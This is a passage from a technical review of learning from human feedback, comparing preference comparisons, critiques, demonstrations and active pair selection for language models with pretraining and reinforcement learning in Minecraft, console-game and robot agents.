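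*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) repeats the diagnosis and tests the methods on simulated teachers with human weaknesses. One teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, which often harmed training. Another skips the question if neither clip reaches a minimum true reward, and a third declares a tie when the clips are about equally good. On Quadruped, agents learned better from the last two than from a teacher that always picked the better clip. Forcing a teacher to choose between two failed attempts may teach the reward model a distinction that does not matter.

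B-Pref also tested the timing of queries. With the total fixed, doubling or halving the number of queries in the first round made little difference in most tasks. These agents had already explored without a reward, so their early clips may have been more informative than those of the 2017 agents.

### Choosing among fluent texts

Almost any reader prefers an English sentence to a string of random tokens, so a labeler's choice between them provides little information, and a pretrained model already writes English. Comparing two English responses is more informative because it can show which kind of English the labeler wants, such as a brief answer or a detailed one, or a blunt letter or a tactful one.

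The number of comparisons needed is at least the bits of uncertainty divided by the bits per answer. If 1,000 styles are equally likely to be the one the labeler wants, there are about 10 bits of uncertainty. Identifying the style then takes at least 19 comparisons at 0.53 bits per answer, or about 340 at 0.03 bits. A pretrained start can lower the uncertainty, because the reward model doesn't have to learn what tact is. It can also lower the bits per answer, because two fluent replies are often about equally good. A real reward model does not choose from a list of 1,000 styles, but both effects appear in the experiments.

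The last layer of Ziegler and colleagues' reward model takes a weighted sum of features computed by the rest of the network, which comes from GPT-2. If one of those features already tracks cheerfulness, training mainly has to give it a large weight. A network with random weights would have had to learn features of language from the same labels. Starting with pretrained features probably helps explain why 5,000 labels were enough for the style tasks, although results got worse with fewer.

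*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses still fewer labels. It trains a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations, on a few hundred labelled examples. The probe then labels a large collection of text for ordinary preference training. The paper claims that this method needs a hundredth as many annotations and consistently improves on both supervised fine-tuning alone and training on random labels.

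The probe's labels contain mistakes, which affected some training algorithms more than others. DPO got worse unless the researchers used label smoothing, which assumes that each label has a small chance of being wrong. A related algorithm, IPO, was robust to the errors. Language models did almost all of the judging, so the hundredfold figure needs to be confirmed with human judges.

Alignment training also changed the features the probe relies on, and it erased those for unusual preferences. Unusual preferences may therefore be easier to find in a base model than in a chatbot trained with RLHF.

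Some preferences take many comparisons to learn, even with a pretrained model. Gao and colleagues' reward models started from pretrained models but did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. They had to predict preferences about instructions of every kind, which is probably harder than recognising one style.

### When judges disagree

Ziegler's team measured agreement on 100 four-way choices for each of two tasks:

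| | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two paid labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers instead. Either way, the researchers agreed with each other much more often than the labelers agreed with anyone.

Disagreement lowers the information in each answer. If two people independently recognise the better of two responses with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed on 73% of two-way comparisons, which corresponds to q = 84%. If either response was equally likely to be the better one beforehand, an answer then carries 0.36 bits instead of 1. This assumes that all the comparisons were equally hard, which they surely weren't.

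Collecting more labels can average out careless errors but not real differences in preference. If half the readers want short summaries and half want long ones, a reward model fitted to everyone's labels learns to score highly a compromise that neither half wants. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to divide a limited number of labels among personas, or types of user with different preferences.

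Even one person can find the question of which summary is better ill-posed. One summary may be accurate but miss the main point, while another includes the point but gets a name wrong. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. Two people may disagree about which fault is worst but still accept that the other has found a fault, so a labeler's work would also be easier to check.

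### How much to judge at once

TAMER's trainers pressed a key as soon as they saw a good or bad move. The same method would work badly for individual tokens. After "The robot walked across the", a reader has no reason to prefer "room" to "street", because the better word depends on a story that the model has not yet written. A person can judge some tokens on their own, such as a wrong digit or a "not" that reverses a fact, but usually needs a complete response to have something to judge.

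Single moments are also a poor basis for judgment in control tasks. Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE learned better on Quadruped from comparisons of longer clips than of single steps, probably because the longer clips provided context. Christiano and colleagues had earlier found that clips worked better than single frames.

A step, such as one line of a calculation, is larger than a token and smaller than the whole response. Suppose a solution has eight steps and contains one mistake, which is equally likely to be in any of them. Marking the answer wrong leaves log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of uncertainty about where the mistake is, which marking the first wrong step removes. Step-level scores therefore suit long solutions, and Clay and colleagues' scores for intermediate steps turned rare success on their mathematics problem into reliable success.

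Scoring each step takes more work from the judge, who has to follow the whole argument. Each step also has to be right or wrong regardless of what comes later, which is usually true of a step in algebra but not of the first half of a joke.

### Demonstrations

A demonstration contains far more information than a comparison. If a pretrained model gives each token of a 240-token answer a probability of 80%, the answer carries about 77 bits, while a comparison between two answers carries at most 1 bit. However, most of the 77 bits concern the writer's choice of words, which the person may not care about.

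In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues' LIMA project fine-tuned a pretrained model on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, without reinforcement learning, to test how much demonstrations alone could achieve. They hypothesised that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, so alignment mostly has to teach it a style. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this hypothesis to explain why the choice of training comparisons made little difference in its experiments.

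In some runs, when small models were trained against a weak automatic judge, the judge preferred their responses more than 90% of the time, but their accuracy on standard tests fell by more than 10%, which shows that further training had changed more than their style.

Mathematics is another hard case for the hypothesis. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), Luo, Liu and colleagues used GRPO to raise a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on five mathematics tests from 27.0% to 38.4%. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that the base model may already have been able to produce most of the new solutions, but people would not usually call solving more problems on the first attempt a change in style.

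Unlike comparisons, demonstrations don't show what is wrong with the model's current answers. Each demonstration shows only one good answer, and someone has to be able to write it.

### Written critiques

A score compresses everything a judge thinks about a response into one number. Luo's team give the example of two responses, one correct but redundant and the other concise but full of typos. Both might receive 0.8, although they need different corrections.

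Their alternative is to train on the critique itself. The model answers a question and a critic comments on the answer. Training then puts the comment in front of the question and makes the answer that received it more likely. To get a good answer later, a user puts a favourable comment in front of the question. The ideal result is

π(y | x, c) = π₀(y | x) · P(c | x, y) / Z

where c is the comment. This is Korbak and colleagues' posterior with an actual comment in place of the event "this text is good", so here the evidence is something that a critic really wrote.

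The Qwen model learned the connection between comments and answers. On 500 competition problems, it scored 68.5% after a favourable comment and 17.1% after a harsh one, compared with 63.8% before training. In a second stage, the model answered new questions after favourable comments, received new critiques and trained on those.

| Training | Mathematics, average of five tests | General reasoning, average of three tests |
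|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Imitating its own correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Critiques, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Imitating its own correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Critiques, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The critiques did about as well as the best method that used scores. This may be because the tests measured whether answers were right, and a score captures most of that information. Advice on a letter or a story would better test what critiques add.

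GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the comments, and no people took part. In a smaller version of the experiment, the trained model scored 35.3% on mathematics with comments that imitated an expert reviewer and 32.8% with comments that imitated an ordinary user. The method's first stage picked one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, although the paper presents the method as needing no answer checking or data filtering. Comments that praised conciseness made the answers shorter and shorter, and training became unstable.

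Luo's team argue that language models may not need the numerical rewards that robots and games needed. The difference in starting points supports this, because a pretrained model already connects the word "redundant" with redundant text, whereas a network with random weights would have to learn English before a comment could help it.

### Labels on the model's current outputs

Once Ziegler's model copied whole sentences and its summaries were nearly always accurate, it still had to learn which sentences to copy. Labels on GPT-2's first summaries contained few examples of that choice. This may be why new labels seemed to help with summaries but not with style.

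In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a much larger benefit. They started with a supervised fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion weights. The offline method collected all its labels on this model's responses, while their own method updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices.

They also changed what the judge saw by sampling from the model's five most likely tokens at each step. A model that always picks its most likely token writes the same response every time, and comparing two identical responses provides 0 bits of information. A policy whose outputs have collapsed has the same problem, because its responses no longer differ in ways that people could judge.

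For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses. An ensemble of reward predictors estimated how uncertain the responses' scores were, and the program used these estimates to choose which two responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the resulting policy did as well as the offline policy did with 200,000.

The tenfold saving comes from several changes at once, so the comparison with offline training does not show how much the choice of pairs contributed by itself. Besides the new labels and the choice of pairs, Asghari's team added a small positive constant to the signal that reinforces each response. Without this constant, online training improved the policy for a while and then ruined it.

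They expect the saving to reach a thousandfold at a million labels, but this is an extrapolation. The choices also came from a simulator, a larger reward model that Google had trained on real human preferences. It includes some randomness when two responses are close, but it doesn't make the errors people make when they are tired or misread a long answer.

### Choosing which pairs to show

Researchers have proposed many rules for choosing which comparisons to label when training language models. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?*, some rules select comparisons where the reward model is uncertain, some also require diverse prompts, and others use an estimate of how strongly a label would change the policy. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that standard criteria from experimental design do not fit preference learning. They report that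 their two algorithms improve label efficiency on real preference data.

Two recent tests reached opposite conclusions about whether choosing pairs is worth the trouble.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses to each prompt from 30 open models of different sizes and families. A reward model estimated each response's quality and how uncertain that estimate was, and a selection rule picked two responses for a language model to compare. The best rules needed as little as a sixth of the labelled data to match or beat earlier ways of building a dataset.

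Those rules favoured pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, which at first seems to contradict the information calculation. Suppose one pair has predicted scores of 2 and 0, another has 1 and 1, and each score could be off by up to 1 in either direction. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first response's chance of winning is between 50% and 98% in the first pair, and between 12% and 88% in the second. A rule that selects the widest range picks the second pair. DeltaUCB, one of the two new rules, picks the first, because 98% is the highest possible chance of winning in either pair.

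A wide range does not guarantee an informative answer. If the two responses that scored 1 really are equally good, the judge will choose at random, and the label will be noise. Pairs with a large gap get more reliable labels. They may also be better training examples, since DPO raises one response's probability relative to the other's and relies on the label to identify the better one.

Oh and colleagues found almost no benefit from using one selection rule to choose pairs of responses instead of choosing them at random. They used DPO to train four models, with 1.7 to 7 billion weights, on each model's own current responses. The rule made no consistent difference to how often judges preferred the trained model, and it made each round of selection and training take about 20 times as long.

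Choosing pairs by the rule did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. Its accuracy on standard tests fell by an average of 12.35% when it trained on random pairs labelled by the weakest judge, but by only 0.39% when the rule chose the pairs. Random pairs ruined some runs and left others intact, so individual results differed widely from the average.

| | Where the responses come from | Source of the labels | Reported saving |
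|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | The current policy | Simulated human choices | Tenfold, together with online training |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 different models | A language model | Up to sixfold |
| Oh and colleagues | The current policy | Reward models and language models | Almost none |

Oh's team suggest that strong pretraining makes random pairs informative enough. This is plausible, but they tested only pretrained models, so they had no weak starting point for comparison. Their rule also chose pairs for which the policy already implied a large difference in reward, without estimating how uncertain that difference was. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about rules that select pairs on which reward models disagree.

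The variety of responses may explain part of the conflict. Thirty models produce some excellent answers, some poor ones and many near-duplicates, so a selection rule can help a lot by avoiding bad pairs. A single fine-tuned model's samples are more alike. However, Asghari's team also sampled from a single model, and their result cannot settle the question because it includes no separate figure for their selection rule.

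The older evidence was just as mixed. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing pairs by disagreement sometimes did worse than choosing them at random. In PEBBLE, choosing uncertain pairs helped on Quadruped but not on the simpler Walker and Cheetah. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues again found that choosing uncertain pairs helped on Quadruped, but spreading queries over different kinds of clip did no better than random choice.

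The language-model studies do not overturn these results, but they suggest that large savings are possible. The evidence for fresh labels is stronger than that for any particular way of choosing pairs. None of the three studies measured the savings with people, who take longer over difficult comparisons and make more mistakes on them. A selection rule that takes 20 times as much computing time could still be worth using if the labels came from doctors or lawyers.

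### Behaviour that nobody sees

Selection rules can only choose among the responses that have been sampled. Suppose a reader would love a summary that pointed out what the writer of a Reddit post had left out, but no sampled summary does this. Whether the reader would like such a summary or not care about it, we would predict the same answer to every available comparison, so any number of these comparisons would give 0 bits of information about which is true.

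The reader could still write such a summary, or mention the omission in a critique. A different model might also produce one, which is an advantage of collecting responses from 30 models. But reinforcement learning would still depend on how often the policy itself produces such summaries.

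## Exchanging the starting points: control agents with pretraining, language models without it

If game agents and language models needed different procedures because they started from different policies, then swapping the starting policies should also swap the difficulties. Language-model methods should work on an agent that has already learned from recordings of people, and a language model with random weights should fail in the same way as a robot that starts out moving at random. Researchers have tried both, but few of their experiments changed only the starting policy.

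### Learning Minecraft from videos

In Minecraft, players gather materials and craft them into tools, which let them gather better materials. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play it with the mouse and keyboard controls that people use, at 20 actions per second. To collect a log, a player facing a tree must attack it for 60 actions in a row. An agent that randomly presses the attack button half the time would manage this about once in 10^18 tries.

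Online videos show what players did but not which keys they pressed. The researchers therefore paid people to play while a program recorded their actions. They trained a model on 1,962 hours of these recordings to predict each action from the frames before and after it. The model predicted 90.6% of keypresses correctly on new recordings, and the researchers used it to label the actions in about 70,000 hours of web video. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings might have been enough to train the model.

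The researchers trained a foundation model on the labelled videos to predict each action from the frames so far, which is next-token prediction with actions in place of words. This model made an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. They then trained it further on videos of people starting a new game, and the resulting early-game model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model.

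Reinforcement learning came next. The goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes, a task that usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. A program gave a reward for each item obtained in the steps toward the pickaxe.

| Starting policy | Extra term | Reward | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Entropy bonus | Almost none | Some sticks, but no reliable supply of logs |
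| Foundation model | KL | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | KL | About 25 | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Early-game model | None | At most 4 | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%. People with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes and found diamonds in 15%, but they made a diamond pickaxe more often than the agent did, in 12% of episodes.

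The random and pretrained agents differed in both their starting point and their extra term. The foundation and early-game models provide a cleaner comparison because both had the KL term and the same reward. The agent that started from the foundation model never learned to smelt iron. Baker and colleagues think this is because the model was too unlikely to do so at the start, even with the right materials. Each result comes from a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between almost no reward and 13. The reward came from a program, so these experiments test the effect of the starting point but not the use of human judgments.

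Starting from a more skilled model did not always give better results. The researchers also trained the foundation model on recordings of people building houses, after which it made 213 times as many crafting tables and could make stone tools. In preliminary experiments, this model improved faster at first under reinforcement learning, but after 800,000 episodes the early-game model overtook it and was more likely to smelt iron. People who have 10 minutes to build a house from wood, sand and dirt have little reason to smelt iron, so imitating them may have made smelting rarer. This result resembles Chen and colleagues' finding that a model's average performance is a poor guide to its coverage.

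### Keeping skills that have not yet earned a reward

The KL term served a different purpose in Minecraft than in language models. The foundation model was trained on video of people smelting iron, so it may have partly learned how, but it never got far enough in the game to do it. While the agent practised chopping trees, each update changed weights that smelting also depended on, so the agent could lose the skill before smelting had ever earned it a reward. Baker and colleagues added the KL term to prevent this.

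Without it, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes, and the agent never got beyond the four items the early-game model could already make. The researchers also had to lower the learning rate for this run, because at the usual rate the agent did not even learn to collect logs. They tried five rates and kept the best, so the choice of rate probably did not put this run at a disadvantage.

They used the forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which becomes large if the agent stops taking actions that the pretrained policy would take. The coefficient began at 0.2 and fell by 0.05% after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, ending at about 0.027. This let the agent move further from human play as it became more capable. In RLHF, the penalty is often part of the goal, because people want the final model to keep writing plausible text.

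In the pretrained runs, the KL term replaced the entropy bonus, so an undecided agent tried what a person might do instead of pressing random keys. The run from random weights kept an entropy bonus of 0.01, the value Christiano and colleagues used for most of their robots. Ziegler and colleagues had also replaced the entropy bonus with a KL term when they moved from robots to text. Here the same change occurred within one game, so the choice between them depends more on the starting policy than on whether the actions are words.

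### The InstructGPT sequence in a console game

*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) applied the same training stages as InstructGPT to an agent for Bleeding Edge, a team combat game for Xbox. Players begin on a small island and leave it by one of three launch pads, which takes about 10 seconds. The researchers wanted the agent to take the same pad every time. Its only input was the screen, and its network used the GPT-2 architecture with 103 million weights.

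| Stage | Human play used for training | Episodes that reached any pad |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 0% |
| Imitation of general play | 9,875 hours | 56% |
| Imitation of successful runs | 300 short recordings selected from the same play | 89% |

A program then compared 1,000 of the agent's own runs. It preferred the chosen pad to the other two, any pad to none, and quick runs to slow ones. The reward model started from the agent's network and needed about 100 comparisons to predict more than 90% of the program's choices on new runs. The researchers estimate that a person could make 100 comparisons in less than an hour. A reward model that received random projections of the screen images did worse at every number of comparisons. Pretrained features can therefore reduce the number of labels needed in a game too, although a human judge would be less consistent than this program.

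For the last stage, they used REINFORCE with one score for each complete run, citing Ahmadian and colleagues' argument that language models don't need PPO. Over 9,600 runs, or about a day of play, the agent learned to take the left pad consistently, even with a reward model trained on 100 comparisons. They didn't need a KL penalty, probably because they trained only the last layer.

The right-hand pad was harder, and an agent trained with the same procedure reached it only about 40% of the time. Players start at one of four places, two of them on the right of the island. Before reinforcement learning, only 1% of the agent's runs that reached the right-hand pad had started from those two places. So in half of all episodes, the agent almost never did what the researchers wanted to reward. A policy needs to show the desired behaviour at least occasionally in each situation it meets, and an average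 over all situations can hide those where it almost never does.

The 300 recordings helped cause this gap. Without them, the agent learned to reach the left and right pads about equally well, but its final success rate was lower. Jelley and colleagues kept the recordings and added a stage in which the agent imitated the 20% of its own runs that the reward model scored highest. It then learned to take the right pad within the same day of practice.

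Jelley and colleagues also trained a network with random weights on the 300 recordings alone. It failed to reach a pad about 20% of the time, compared with about 10% for the pretrained agent. The pretrained agent also seemed better at recovering when it went off course. General pretraining helped, but the 300 recordings were enough to produce a usable policy for this short task. Because a random agent rarely leaves the starting area, they inferred that reinforcement learning from random weights would be difficult.

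### Robots that improve with practice

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that receives camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence improved such a model on tasks like folding laundry and assembling boxes. They first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and types of robot. Their method, RECAP, then repeats three steps:

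1. The robot attempts the task, and each attempt receives a label for success or failure. An expert can take over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. A value function learns from all the attempts so far to predict how long the robot will take to succeed.
3. A program uses these predictions to mark each recorded action as better than expected or not. The policy trains on all the actions together with their marks.

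Afterwards, the robot acts as though its next action were already marked "better than expected". The team start from the KL-regularised optimum that language-model researchers use, with an action's advantage in place of a response's reward. They then use a closely related formula:

π̂(a) = π₀(a) · P(I | a)^β / Z

where I means "this action is an improvement". At β = 1, Bayes' rule makes this equal to π₀(a | I), which is exactly what the marks teach the policy. Here a larger β moves the policy further from its reference, the reverse of β in the KL penalty.

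Suppose a robot grips a cup by the handle 30% of the time and by the rim 70%. The handle grip has a 0.8 probability of being an improvement, and the rim grip has a 0.2 probability. Multiplying each grip's frequency by its probability gives 0.24 for the handle and 0.14 for the rim, so at β = 1 the robot would use the handle 63% of the time. At β = 2, it would use the handle 87% of the time.

On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The expert's corrections also gave the policy new demonstrations, so the gains did not come from reinforcement learning alone. The policy could already perform some version of the tasks, so the results show that feedback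 can make a capable policy more reliable, but not how well training from a random start would have worked.

Researchers have also applied language-model algorithms more directly to pretrained robots. Amin and colleagues cite earlier work that used DPO on human preferences to train robots to pick up and place objects, and PPO and REINFORCE for tasks such as moving a bowl. Shenfeld and colleagues used GRPO without a KL penalty to train their robot to pick up a can.

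### Legged robots that need no pretraining

Simulated legged robots are the main exception. Christiano and colleagues trained theirs from random weights, and after 700 human comparisons the robots performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Clay and colleagues note that policies that start out random often learn complex new tasks, and cite *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots* (Cheng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) and *KungfuBot* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2025), which is about fast, difficult movements by humanoid robots.

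These robots can learn without pretraining because simulators can run many attempts quickly and a dense reward makes most attempts informative. A random twitch of Walker's leg is about as likely to move the body forwards as backwards, so even the first episodes contain better and worse movements. The Minecraft agent, by contrast, received no reward for the first 59 blows to a tree. Baker's reward counted every item on the way to the diamond pickaxe, but players often needed more than 10,000 actions to get from an iron pickaxe to a diamond.

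A random start therefore does not by itself make a control task hard. If a robot earned a reward only for finishing an obstacle course, it would face the same problem as the Minecraft agent, even with the same legs and simulator. It might also make some progress without human data, as PEBBLE's agents did when they explored before anyone judged their behaviour.

### Text from a random policy

Before large pretrained models were available, researchers tried to train text generators with reinforcement learning. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues trained small networks to write headlines, translate German into English and caption images. The reward measured how closely the output matched a human-written text. When they started REINFORCE from a random policy, they could never make it converge in a reasonable time.

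The headline task shows why. Its reward, ROUGE-2, is the share of adjacent word pairs in the human headline that also appear in the model's. A ten-word headline has nine such pairs. If a random policy writes ten words from the model's vocabulary of 6,828, the expected number of matches is

9 × 9 / 6,828² ≈ 1 / 576,000

The training set had 179,414 headlines, so the policy would have to go through all of them about three times to find one matching word pair, which would earn a reward of only 1/9. Although ROUGE-2 gives partial credit, its reward is effectively sparse for a policy this bad.

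Supervised training makes the search much smaller. Ranzato and colleagues measured the difference by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing among at each step. A random model's perplexity was about 10,000, close to the size of the vocabulary, while a trained model's was 50. For a ten-word sequence, the effective number of choices falls from 10^40 to about 10^17.

Their method, MIXER, began with ordinary next-word training on human-written text. It then used REINFORCE for the end of each text, extending that part backwards two or three words at a time. With a 15-word limit and steps of three words, for example, the model first learned words 1 to 12 from the human text and chose the last three itself. In the next stage it chose the last six, and so on until it wrote the whole text.

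| Task | Next-word training only | MIXER |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.0 | 16.2 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.7 | 20.7 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 29.2 |

BLEU, like ROUGE, measures overlap with a human-written text. On headlines, training for ROUGE-2 lowered the BLEU score from 8.2 to 5.8, while training for BLEU raised it to 9.3. A good starting point let the policy improve its reward, but did not ensure that it improved on a similar measure.

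The failure from a random start matches what happened in Minecraft. But MIXER differed from the failed runs in both its start and its gradual schedule, and the researchers found the schedule important on all three tasks. Mixing the two kinds of training from the beginning, without the schedule, also failed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning For Sequence to Sequence Models* (2018) reports that such models began with next-word training and switched slowly to REINFORCE. Ziegler and colleagues later switched GPT-2 to reinforcement learning without phasing it in a few words at a time, and Ahmadian and colleagues succeeded with plain REINFORCE. Their models were much larger and were trained on far more text, so a better start may have made the schedule unnecessary.

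### Feedback from the first token

A language model can benefit from feedback even when its weights are still random. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens, using preference scores from the beginning. They wanted the models to avoid offensive language, personal information and badly formatted Python code.

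Conditional training was the best method overall. A program scored every sentence or line of code in the training text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict the text together with the markers, and was later given a "good" marker to start from when generating text. Its text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

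Starting from random weights did no harm because each position in the training text already had a next token to learn from, and the marker only labelled the kind of text. Ranzato's random policy, however, had to generate a good text before it could learn from one. The difficulty therefore comes from learning by trial and error with a policy that almost never succeeds, and not from random weights as such.

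Korbak and colleagues also tested whether feedback could be introduced later in pretraining. They took ordinary models that had completed half or nine-tenths of their pretraining and used markers for the rest, which kept the total amount of text about the same. The model trained with markers throughout produced 0.0013 detected items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 for the model that received markers from halfway and 0.0023 for the one that received them only near the end. Training with markers throughout also helped against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The model trained this way leaked as much personal information as a fine-tuned model only after ten rounds of searching for such prompts, while the fine-tuned model reached that level after one.

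This comparison shows the effect of timing fairly cleanly, but it does not show that the method would beat RLHF. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning fine-tuning with a KL penalty, but left it out of the comparison because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in their setup. The models were small, and the conditional model did worse than an ordinary one on programming tests.

Software scored the text instead of people. A classifier trained on labelled comments scored toxicity, and other tools checked for personal information and bad formatting. If the sentences averaged 20 tokens, the text contained about 166 million of them, and a person judging one every four seconds would need about 90 years of full-time work to score them all.

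RECAP uses nearly the same method for robots, but marks actions instead of sentences. Both teams considered giving good examples more weight instead of marking them. Korbak and colleagues tried weighting each sentence by exp(r/β), the factor in the KL-regularised optimum, but this reduced bad text only slightly and made the model less capable. Amin and colleagues object that such weighting nearly discards much of the data. Marking a bad example lets the model learn from it without imitating it later.

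### What still separates control from text

Text records the writer's actions, because the words are the actions, but a video of a game does not record keypresses, nor does a video of a person folding a shirt record the torques a robot would need. Baker's 70,000 hours contain about 5 billion actions, which is similar to the number of tokens in Korbak's experiment but about a thousandth of the number Olmo 3 was trained on. Jelley's 9,875 hours, at 10 actions per second, contain about 360 million.

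Both game teams avoided continuous actions by dividing movements into discrete steps. The Minecraft agent chose among 8,641 combinations of buttons and, when it moved the mouse, among 121 movements, so its choices were much like a small vocabulary. Amin's robot produces continuous movements with a method called flow matching, which does not readily give the probability of an action. REINFORCE, PPO and the usual KL penalty all need that probability, which is one reason the team used marks instead.

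Errors can compound when a policy imitates people, because it has learned mainly from situations that people get into. A mistake may put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another. A Minecraft episode has 12,000 actions, so even an agent that got 99.9% of them right would have only about a 1 in 160,000 chance of making no mistakes. The agent therefore needs to be able to recover. Amin's expert corrections provide examples of recovery, and Jelley's pretrained agent seems to have learned some recovery behaviour from general play.

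Text has the same problem, which Ranzato and colleagues call exposure bias. During next-word training, a model sees only words that people wrote, but when it generates text, it has to continue from its own. The problem is less severe in text than in control, because a wrong word remains but rarely prevents the model from continuing, while dropping a cup can end a robot's attempt.

The same movement can succeed once and fail the next time by chance, because a box sticks or a cloth slips. Learning only from successful attempts would also reward lucky gambles, as in Levine's example of the robot at the ditch. In principle, the advantage avoids this because it averages over possible outcomes, but a single recorded attempt gives only a rough estimate of that average.

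Baker's agents played about 1.4 million 10-minute episodes of Minecraft, or nearly 27 years of play. The researchers did this in about six days by running many copies of the game on more than 56,000 processors. A single physical robot would need the full 27 years, and someone would have to reset the task after each attempt. Even a pretrained robot therefore cannot practise as much as a language model can, so it gains more from an expert who shows it how to correct a mistake.
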